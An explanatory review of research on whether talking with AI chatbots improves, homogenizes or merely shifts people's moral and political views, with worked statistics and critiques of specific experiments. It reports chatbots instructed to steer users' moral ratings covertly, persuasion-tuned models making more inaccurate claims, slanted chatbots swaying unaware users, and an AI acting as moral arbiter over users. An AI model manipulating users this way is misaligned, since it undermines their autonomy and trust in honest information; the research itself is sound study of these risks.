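# Does talking with AI improve, homogenize or merely shift people's moral views?

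## What does it mean to improve, homogenize or shift moral views?

Many people now ask chatbots personal and moral questions, such as whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, how much they owe an ageing parent, or whether they were wrong to lose their temper. Researchers have begun to measure how these conversations affect people's moral views, meaning their judgments about what is right, wrong, permitted or owed. The conversations might improve those views, make them more alike across the population, or just move them in whatever direction the chatbot leans.

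Most young people already ask AI for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 68% includes all kinds of advice, so it doesn't show how many had asked for moral advice.

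*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of that group, 53%, or about one American adult in seven, agreed that they turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. In Britain, Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems, and a quarter had "meaningful" conversations with them at least occasionally. The questionnaire's examples of a meaningful conversation included exchanging thoughts about religion and morality, but also discussing politics or music.

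Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million actual conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found that roughly 6% sought guidance on what the user personally should do. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these, and ethics shared the rest with law, parenting, spirituality and personal development. Ethics was therefore the main topic of at most about 1.4% of all conversations, and probably of far fewer. That surely undercounts moral talk, because Anthropic classified each conversation by its most prominent topic, so a user who asked whether to leave a sick husband would count under relationships. It also left out requests for opinions in general terms, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

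Zheng, Law and colleagues, in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asked 695 American adults how often they seek moral advice from AI chatbots. They were more interested in who seeks this advice than in how many people do. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two studies), mostly because they sought moral advice more often from everyone. If that is right, people who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually already get advice from friends, family and clergy.

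### Where a chatbot's moral leanings come from

A chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train to produce text. They first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, which is full of moral judgments from advice columns, court rulings, sermons and forum arguments. A model that predicts this writing well has learned which acts people usually condemn and what reasons they usually give. It has learned more from people who write a lot in the languages that dominate the training text than from people who write little.

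Next, human raters compare the model's answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make that kind of answer more likely. If raters regularly prefer answers that advise telling a friend the truth over answers that advise tact, the model will come to lean toward candour, even though nobody wrote a rule about it.

Some AI developers write their principles down. Anthropic has a document it calls a constitution, whose central aim is that Claude be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". The text has no effect until it is used in training. For relationship advice, Anthropic invented scenarios, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the responses matched the conduct the constitution describes.

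The resulting leanings are partly an empirical question. When Anthropic sorted the values that Claude expressed in ordinary conversations, the most common were professionalism, clarity and transparency. These mainly describe how a good assistant behaves, and it's hard to infer from them what Claude would advise on euthanasia. But they aren't neutral, because an adviser that values transparency will probably favor confessing when a user asks whether to confess to something.

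### Better, closer together, or just moved

Moral improvement is a change that makes a moral view better by some stated standard, such as better reasons, better information or greater coherence. Philosophers disagree about which standard to use. Homogenization is a fall in the spread of views across a population, whichever way the average moves, so it cannot happen to a single person. Drift, also called a mere shift, is a change in moral views that does not depend on whether the new view is better supported. Identifying drift therefore requires knowing why the view changed.

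Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, draw a distinction that helps in understanding drift. A person may change her mind because a chatbot's reasons convince her, or because she defers to it. Moral deference means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without weighing the reasons for it. Someone who defers would have adopted the opposite view if the chatbot had advised it, so whether her view is well supported depends entirely on the quality of the adviser.

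The definitions measure different things, so one conversation can produce several of these outcomes at once. If everyone in a town has the same false belief about how a vaccine works, and a chatbot corrects it, their views on compulsory vaccination may become both better informed and more alike. If they all copy the chatbot's verdict, their views also become more alike, but through drift. A person might also drift into a better view, for example if flattery nudges him toward a conclusion that happens to have stronger arguments behind it. That counts as improvement only if we judge his conclusion and ignore his reasons.

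To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose five people rate how right it is to report a colleague who pads small expense claims, on a scale from 0 (clearly wrong) to 10 (clearly right). Their ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, with a mean of 5. The standard deviation measures spread, or roughly how far a typical rating lies from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances here are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4, so the standard deviation is 2.

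Now suppose the five all talk with Chatbot A, or all with Chatbot B, and then rate the act again. The last three rows of the table give the average distance between the five ratings and each of three possible "right answers".

| | Before | After Chatbot A | After Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.63 | 2 |
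| Average distance from 3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average distance from 6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Average distance from 9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

After Chatbot A, the group's views converged, as the gap between the most lenient person and the strictest shrank from six points to two. After Chatbot B, everyone's score rose by two points, so the group's views shifted but its members disagreed as much as before. An experimenter who compared only the averages would conclude that Chatbot B had the larger effect (a two-point change rather than one) and would miss that Chatbot A reduced disagreement.

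Whether anyone improved depends on which rating is best supported. If it is 6, Chatbot A brought the group much closer to it and Chatbot B made no difference on average. If it is 9, both helped and Chatbot B helped more. If it is 3, both did harm. We can't tell from the ratings which of these is best supported. This scoring also assumes that improvement means moving closer to some number. If improvement means having better reasons, a person who answers 5 both before and after may have improved a good deal, because she can now explain why the case is hard.

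The ratings also don't show whether people's views drifted. Chatbot B might have truthfully pointed out that the padded claims drained a fund for injured staff, or it might have repeated with great confidence that reporting is right. Both conversations could produce ratings of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, but only the second looks like drift. To tell them apart, researchers need an experiment that varies the quality of the reasons as well as recording the ratings.

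Measures of spread can mislead in two ways. First, scores can't go past the ends of the scale. If Chatbot B had pushed everyone up by three points, the person who started at 8 would have stopped at 10, and the standard deviation would have dropped to about 1.72 even though the chatbot pushed everyone equally hard. Second, the result depends on which population is measured. If half a country used a chatbot that drew its users toward 2 and the other half used one that drew its users toward 8, views would converge among the users of each chatbot while the country as a whole split into two groups.

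### What exactly has changed

"Moral views" covers several things that an experiment might record. One is a judgment about a case, such as whether it was right to report a colleague. Another is a general principle, such as that loyalty to workmates never excuses covering up theft. A person who learns a new fact about the case may reverse the judgment but keep the principle. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) partly separates the two. It collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum and compared people with language models on their verdicts and on the values that appeared in their explanations. Two advisers may agree, for example, that someone acted badly while one appeals to honesty and the other to family duty. Comparing values still does not test principles, since people can cite honesty in one case and ignore it in the next.

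A stated opinion, by contrast, is what someone ticks on a questionnaire or tells another person, often about a public question such as whether the law should protect whistleblowers. It may reflect a private conviction or a guess about what the experimenter wants to hear. Behaviour is what the person actually does, such as whether they report wrongdoing at work.

Most of what researchers can easily collect is evidence of people's stated views. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Zheng and colleagues caution that people who seek moral advice from a chatbot do not necessarily follow it. A two-point change on a rating scale is therefore good evidence that someone's rating changed, weaker evidence that their principles changed, and even weaker evidence that they will act differently.

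### Directed and default conversations

The chatbot's instructions also matter. In a directed conversation, someone has told the chatbot to move the user toward a given view. In a default conversation, nobody has given it a persuasive goal, so any influence comes from its ordinary leanings and how the user frames the question.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is an experiment with directed conversations. Its researchers told the chatbot to steer people's ratings of moral questions up or down without ever revealing the direction. They also told it to keep a respectful and neutral tone, to restate the other side's reasons before adding a new perspective, and to end each round with a question. A user could find such a conversation hard to distinguish from a default one.

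Experiments that instruct a chatbot to push people toward a particular view are the right way to measure how far it can move them. They reveal much less about how ordinary use changes people's views, because the experimenter picks the direction. If the chatbot pushes half the participants up a scale and half down, the average may stay the same and the spread may well grow, but neither result shows whether chatbots homogenize views in daily life. Answering that question requires studying conversations in which nobody has told the chatbot what view to promote, or finding evidence that a company or government is using chatbots to push a great many users in the same direction.

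Even by default, with no instruction to persuade, a chatbot can press a moral view on someone simply because the user keeps asking for a verdict. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a pattern in which the AI acted as a moral arbiter over spending, dating, drug use and careers, sometimes across more than 200 exchanges. The AI told users what they "should" and "must" do. Users asked whether they were doing the right thing, answered "you're right" and "I'll do it", and often took over the AI's moral vocabulary. The study describes these users as adopting the AI's standards without independent moral reasoning, which is a strong reading of a transcript, since people also think when they are not typing.

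## Do conversations with a chatbot change moral judgments?

In late 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, researchers first tested whether its moral advice sways people. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, in new wording and a new conversation each time. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed them to people who were about to judge the trolley problem, a standard philosophical case. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. Most people approve of throwing the switch but not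 of pushing the stranger.

Each participant read one answer, attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", and then gave a judgment. In both versions, people found the sacrifice more acceptable if they had read an argument for it, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made without it differed between the two advice groups nearly as much as their actual judgments did. Because the advice was assigned at random, these judgments should have been about the same in both groups if people could set the advice aside. Many participants had evidently adopted the chatbot's position and thought they had held it all along.

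People read a screenshot and could not reply, so this was not yet a test of conversation. They also judged only once, so the experiment compares groups and can't show how far any individual's judgment moved or how long the change lasted. Of the 1,851 people recruited, the analysis covers only the 767 (41%) who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers had planned this exclusion in advance, but it leaves the more attentive participants, on whom the advice probably had more effect than on people who skimmed it.

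Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT corrupts moral judgment, because an adviser that argues both sides of the same question at random can't be a reliable guide. Newer models aren't random in quite the same way, but their answers still depend heavily on how a question is worded. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, seldom endorsed the sacrifice when the question began "Should I…?", because that phrasing triggered safety refusals. When the question began "Is it morally permissible…?", 99% of its answers favored the sacrifice. Two users with the same dilemma might therefore get very different impressions of what the chatbot recommends.

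### Two chatbots with opposite principles

A later pair of experiments used live conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4o one of two sets of principles. Under the deontological, or rule-based, set, some harms are wrong even when they would do more good than bad. Under the utilitarian, or outcome-based, set, the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of these two chatbots and, after each discussion, judged whether the act described was appropriate. The discussions averaged fewer than three exchanges per dilemma. Because the researchers had chosen each chatbot's position, these were closer to directed conversations than to default ones.

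The researchers scored the answers with process dissociation, a method that addresses an old problem in trolley experiments. Someone who approves of killing one person to save five may care a lot about saving lives or may just not mind killing very much, and counting approvals can't separate the two. The researchers therefore used ten dilemmas in which a harmful act brings a net benefit and ten in which a similar act does not. Judging by moral rules and judging by outcomes lead to opposite answers in the first ten, but both lead to the conclusion that the act is wrong in the other ten.

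The method assumes that outcomes settle a person's answer with probability U. When outcomes don't settle it, a rule against harm does so with probability R. A person then rejects a harm that brings no net benefit either because of its outcome or, failing that, because of the rule. She rejects a beneficial harm only when outcomes don't settle her answer and the rule does:

- Share of harms rejected when there is no net benefit = U + (1 − U) × R
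- Share of harms rejected when there is a net benefit = (1 − U) × R

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and R follows from the second line:

- Outcome score: U = share rejected without benefit − share rejected with benefit
- Rule score: R = share rejected with benefit ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose a woman rejects 90% of the harmful acts that bring no net benefit and 60% of those that do. Her outcome score is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and her rule score is 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.86. A man who rejects 60% of both kinds rejects the same share of trolley-type cases, where the harm brings a net benefit, but his outcome score is 0 and his rule score is 0.60. A net benefit makes no difference to his judgments, and he is less firmly against harm than she is.

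The rule score can't be calculated for a person whose answers always follow outcomes, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. The researchers excluded one such person from the first experiment and four from the second. If the outcome-based chatbot helped make them so consistent, excluding them slightly understates its effect.

### The effect after two weeks

In the first experiment, 124 people completed three rounds. They judged the dilemmas alone, then a week later while talking with one of the chatbots, and then alone again two weeks after that. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The researchers rescaled the scores so that zero is roughly the average of all measurements and one unit is about one standard deviation.

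| Chatbot | Score | Before | After talking | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule | −0.23 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.37 (0.94) |
| Rule-based | Outcome | −0.18 (0.75) | −0.34 (0.97) | −0.33 (1.04) |
| Outcome-based | Rule | −0.25 (0.77) | −0.30 (1.14) | −0.15 (1.05) |
| Outcome-based | Outcome | −0.24 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.44 (1.05) |

The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores by 0.83, and the outcome-based chatbot raised their outcome scores by 0.84. Two weeks later, the gains were still 0.60 and 0.68, or about 72% and 81% of the original increases. This is strong evidence that the chatbots caused the change, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot and both groups answered the same dilemmas on the same schedule. The evidence is a little weaker because more than a fifth of the 160 people who started did not finish all three rounds.

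The researchers took the two-week result as a sign that people had internalized the arguments and were not just going along with the chatbot. They may be right, but the last round reused the 20 dilemmas from the earlier ones. Someone who remembers deciding that the patient should not die for his organs will probably decide so again, whether or not her principles have changed. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have been a better test.

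The standard deviations are also interesting, because they bear on whether the chatbots made people more alike. On the whole they didn't. The spread of rule scores among people who talked with the rule-based chatbot barely changed (0.87 before, 0.84 after), and the spread of outcome scores among people who talked with the outcome-based chatbot grew from 0.78 to 0.95. The group moved a long way without bunching together, probably because some people followed the chatbot closely while others ignored it. If we treat the two groups as one population of equal halves, the standard deviation of outcome scores rose from about 0.77 to about 1.07. So chatbots with opposite principles, each talking to half of the public, would on these figures leave people further apart. (The wide spread of rule scores after talking with the outcome-based chatbot means less, since dividing by 1 − U exaggerates small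 differences when U is large.)

### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment added a group that judged the dilemmas without any chatbot. It had 274 American participants. The rule-based chatbot raised rule scores by 0.77 standard deviations relative to the group without a chatbot, and lowered outcome scores by 0.75. The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome scores by 0.67 and left rule scores about where they were. (Researchers call this kind of figure Cohen's d: the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation. They usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

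All participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with each one and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination, euthanasia, the death penalty, restrictions on owning guns and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed any of them as policies.

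The researchers reported that the rule-based chatbot made people more negative about the policies through its effect on their rule scores. This held for agreement with ten of the 11 policies and for voting intentions on all 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any of them. The researchers' explanation, proposed in advance, is that people who think in terms of rules object more to doing harm than to allowing it. Approving a new policy is an action that could make them responsible for a wrong, so leaving the law alone feels safer. People who think in terms of outcomes have no shared reason to vote either way, because they disagree about what the outcomes would be. For example, two people who both want to save the most lives may disagree about whether a gun ban would do that.

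The pattern fits this explanation. The effects were negative both for policies that American liberals tend to favor, such as abortion freedom, and for policies that conservatives tend to favor, such as the death penalty, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have moved people to the left or right. But every policy on the list was new, and several involve direct harm or coercion, so a rule against harm would count against them even if they were already law. Asking people whether to repeal the same policies would help separate these explanations.

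The claim that the chatbot changed policy views at all has a larger problem. The reported figures are indirect effects, calculated by multiplying how much the chatbot raised rule scores (0.63 units) by the difference in policy ratings associated with each extra unit of rule score. For abortion freedom, the product was −0.52 points, so the second number must have been roughly −0.8. Random assignment justifies treating the first number as a causal effect, but not the second. Religious people, for example, may both have higher rule scores and dislike abortion, without either causing the other.

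An indirect effect can therefore be statistically significant even when people who talked with the chatbot and people who didn't gave a policy the same average rating. The relevant figure is the total effect, the difference between those two averages. The researchers based their conclusion on the indirect effects and put the rest of the analysis in a supplement. Without significant total effects, the experiment shows that the chatbot raised rule scores and that people with higher rule scores liked these policies less, but not that talking with the chatbot turned anyone against them. Some of the indirect effects are also borderline. For voting on compulsory military service, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.47 to −0.001.

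### A chatbot that pushes toward the middle

The Hong Kong experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used milder and more familiar cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance, or a father who requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. The 53 participants, mostly students, rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. They then spent five minutes speaking with a chatbot, which replied in text, and rated the act again. In four of the eight cases, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating, while in the other four it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again.

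The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if she had rated it below 5. If she had rated it exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Among people who had started low, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 immediately and to 4.67 after two weeks. Among people who had started high, it fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. In the cases where the chatbot had talked about pets, the average barely changed.

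This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. Suppose a woman would usually rate the manager at about 6, but her answer varies by a point or two with her mood. If she says 8 today, her next answer will probably be lower whatever anyone tells her, and if she says 4, it will probably be higher. A chatbot that always tries to lower high ratings and raise low ones will therefore seem to succeed even if it has no influence. The steady average in the pet conversations doesn't rule this out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out.

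In their supplement, the researchers answer this by splitting the pet-conversation cases into those that people first rated above 5 and those they rated below 5, then comparing each group with the argued cases that started on the same side. Over the five minutes of conversation, neither group's ratings changed significantly when the chatbot talked about pets, but both changed when it argued. This is a good reply for the immediate effect.

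It works less well for the two-week effect. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high ratings in the pet conversations fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued down did not. The researchers interpreted this as lasting persuasion, with regression to the mean only in the comparison cases. But it also means that the comparison ratings were moving closer to the ones the chatbot had argued down. We would want to know whether, from the first rating to the last, people moved further on cases the chatbot had argued about than on cases with similar starting ratings that it hadn't, but the researchers did not report that test. On the strict side, even the comparison between the second rating and the follow-up was not significant.

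The evidence for the strict direction is limited. The main analysis of direction includes only the 26 people who gave an initial rating below 5 to at least one case the chatbot argued about and who returned for the follow-up.

The overall effect, which combines both directions, was also far smaller than the effect in each direction. The researchers calculated it by dividing each change by the first rating and counting it as positive if it moved in the chatbot's direction. The average was about 9% right after the conversation and 16% two weeks later, compared with −2% and 3% for the pet conversations. They reported a Cohen's d of 0.18 and 0.41 for these differences, compared with 0.74 to 1.58 for the immediate effects in each direction.

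Those figures don't fit well with the article's other numbers. One common version of d for experiments that compare people with themselves is the test statistic t divided by the square root of the number of people, which gives about 0.49 and 0.31 for the overall effect. The rise of 1.25 points among people who started low is about 0.95 standard deviations of the ratings, not 1.58. The raw changes of half a point down and 1.25 points up on a nine-point scale are a safer guide. According to the abstract, the effect also got stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation.

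Even the immediate effect has another possible explanation. The comparison conversations weren't about the moral case, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the chatbot had discussed the manager and his relative without taking a side. Five minutes of thinking about the manager's motives, the other candidates and the harm to the company might well moderate an extreme first reaction, and this experiment can't distinguish that from people following the chatbot. The experiment with rule-based and outcome-based chatbots doesn't have this weakness, because the side each chatbot argued didn't depend on what the person had said before. It is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can move similar people in opposite directions.

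The researchers also concluded that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them, because they rated the arguing chatbot and the pet-loving one as equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. The trolley experiment tested awareness more directly, by having participants say what they would have thought without the advice.

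### Is there anything special about advice from AI?

Human advisers may sway people just as easily as AI does. Wolff's doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), compared human and AI advice in four studies and found no meaningful difference in their influence. The studies used written advice on sacrificial dilemmas, like the trolley problem, and on everyday ones. In the everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's decisions. When a human and an AI gave conflicting advice, what the advice said and how helpful it seemed determined which people followed, not whether it was labeled human or AI. People who had already made a decision often reversed it when either adviser disagreed.

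*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, had a similar result. The cadets gave a first judgment on a dilemma about the use of force and then received a written recommendation from a robotic or a human adviser. About half moved toward the utilitarian option, whichever adviser they had. They then received the opposite recommendation, to put protecting civilians first, and most of those who had moved changed their minds again, often returning to their first judgment. This makes the two-week results look less alarming, because people in those experiments heard from only one adviser. In ordinary life, people who get moral advice from a chatbot may well hear the opposing view from someone else soon afterward.

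In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, yet they still tended to adjust their own judgments toward the AI's advice. Surveys that ask people whether they trust AI on moral questions are therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them. Why people follow an adviser they trust less, and whether they weigh its reasons, is a separate question. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) suggests that the reasons may not be essential.

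In the 12-country study, AI advice had more effect when it was rule-based. Similarly, in Wolff's first study, which used nine sacrificial dilemmas, rule-based advice reliably increased rule-based choices, while utilitarian advice did little. But in the live experiments, the outcome-based chatbot moved people about as far as the rule-based one. Perhaps a utilitarian case takes some back-and-forth to make, because readers usually object at first to "kill one to save five" and can't get a reply from a written recommendation. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differ in their dilemmas and measures. If it is right, experiments with written advice underestimate how far a chatbot can move people toward views that seem repugnant at first.

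### From experiments to everyday use

The experiments leave little doubt that a chatbot can change moral judgments, in opposite directions depending on the principles someone gives it. The best evidence that the change lasts two weeks comes from the 124 people who talked with the rule-based or the outcome-based chatbot. Because both chatbots changed people's judgments, a change alone isn't evidence that someone's view improved.

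It is much less clear how far this carries over to ordinary use, because none of the live experiments used default conversations. In default conversations, a chatbot may take a weaker position, lay out both sides, or give an answer that depends on how the question is phrased, as GPT-4o did. Its effect could be much smaller than 0.8 standard deviations. The effect could also be larger over time, because someone who consults a chatbot every week for years gets far more advice than participants received in one session. *Robots in the moral loop* calls for studies that repeat the advice over many dilemmas, to see whether people gradually adopt an adviser's moral outlook.

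The live experiments also didn't measure what people do. The policy votes were hypothetical, and nobody had to report a manager or turn down a relative. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment did answer a question closer to action, about how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. Their punishment ratings shifted slightly in the direction the chatbot had argued for immediately after the conversation, but the overall effect was gone two weeks later. The researchers point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment. If that is the reason, even a lasting change in how wrong people think an act is may not carry over to what they think should be done about it.

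## What do studies of political persuasion add?

The live experiments on moral judgment had between 53 and 274 participants. Studies of political persuasion have been far larger, and many of the issues they cover are partly moral. For example, whether unauthorized immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents depends on what the policy would cost and on what a state owes people who live there without permission.

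With thousands of participants, researchers can vary how a chatbot argues and see which arguments change people's minds. This is relevant to whether views improve, since someone who changes her view because she learned something relevant has a better claim to have improved it than someone who gave in to a confident tone.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive model in its ordinary form, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people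 recontacted a month after talking with an earlier version, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Specialized training had a larger effect. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's views. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one based on its predictions. This added 2.3 points for freely available models, though less for commercial ones. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

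The researchers also varied the chatbots' instructions. Chatbots told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling chatbots to connect the conclusion to the listener's own moral values, known as moral reframing, worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional factual claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be much weaker.

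### More persuasive and less accurate

A fact-checking model, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average shift was 9.4 points, and an average of 16% of claims were inaccurate.

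The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Errors may simply become more common when a chatbot has to produce many claims quickly.

People also have trouble noticing the errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think that the other side had lied.

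A rough calculation shows what this could mean for whether AI improves people's views. If all of the persuasion in the 2025 experiments came from factual claims, and each claim was equally persuasive whether true or false, accurate claims would account for 7.9 of the 9.4 points in the average condition and 11.2 of the 15.9 points in the most persuasive ones. About half of the 6.5 extra points would come from accurate claims and half from inaccurate ones, so making the chatbot more persuasive would have increased how much it informed people and how much it misled them by roughly equal amounts.

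### Do the results hold for newer models?

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. AI beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed. This cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it argued. The limits also left less room for examples and explanations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts.

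One of these experiments also measured behaviour, which the live moral experiments did not. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The AI's effect on policy views also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again after five to ten months. One or a few conversations therefore seem unlikely to change most people's politics for long, though the researchers note that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI.

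The instruction to use facts had worked in Britain, but it gave no overall advantage in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. The issues were the minimum wage and college tuition for unauthorized immigrants. On tuition, talking with a chatbot raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. In the second of the study's two experiments, the instruction to use facts seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, while GPT-5's effect fell from 20 percentage points to 11.

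Without that instruction, the chatbots cited less evidence and appealed more to moral values, yet they were about as persuasive overall. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts account for nearly all of the persuasion. Chen and colleagues also found that attitudes changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested political action, such as signing a petition. That is weaker evidence about what persuades people, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone it has already persuaded.

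### Voters and slanted chatbots

People may be harder to persuade when they already know a lot about the question. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that remained after a month. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The effects were above 10 points in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Voters probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics.

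Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed the candidates' policies than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. They were instructed to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate, though chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more errors. But accuracy alone doesn't show that voters became better informed. David Rand, a senior researcher on both this study and the 77,000-person one, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

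The voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant, and didn't tell participants about any slant. In one task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most treated it like a search engine, and 81% of first messages just asked what the topic was.

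In the other task, participants imagined they were a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. The table shows how the average share for each service changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot's slant opposed the participant's party.

| Service | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
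|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last were statistically significant. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different considerations. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. A Democrat who moved money from schools to the police after talking with the conservative chatbot may have given safety more weight, or just taken the chatbot's advice, without learning any new facts. Nearly half of the participants asked their chatbot for its opinion on the budget, while only a fifth asked for factual information.

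About 54% of the people who talked with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, but it seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who didn't notice it. Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

Their results on the obscure topics also show that one slanted chatbot can affect the spread of views differently depending on the topic. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, relative to the neutral chatbot. That would shift both parties without bringing them closer together. On topics that conservatives usually support, it raised support among Democrats but not detectably among Republicans, who mostly agreed already, so the gap between the parties would narrow.

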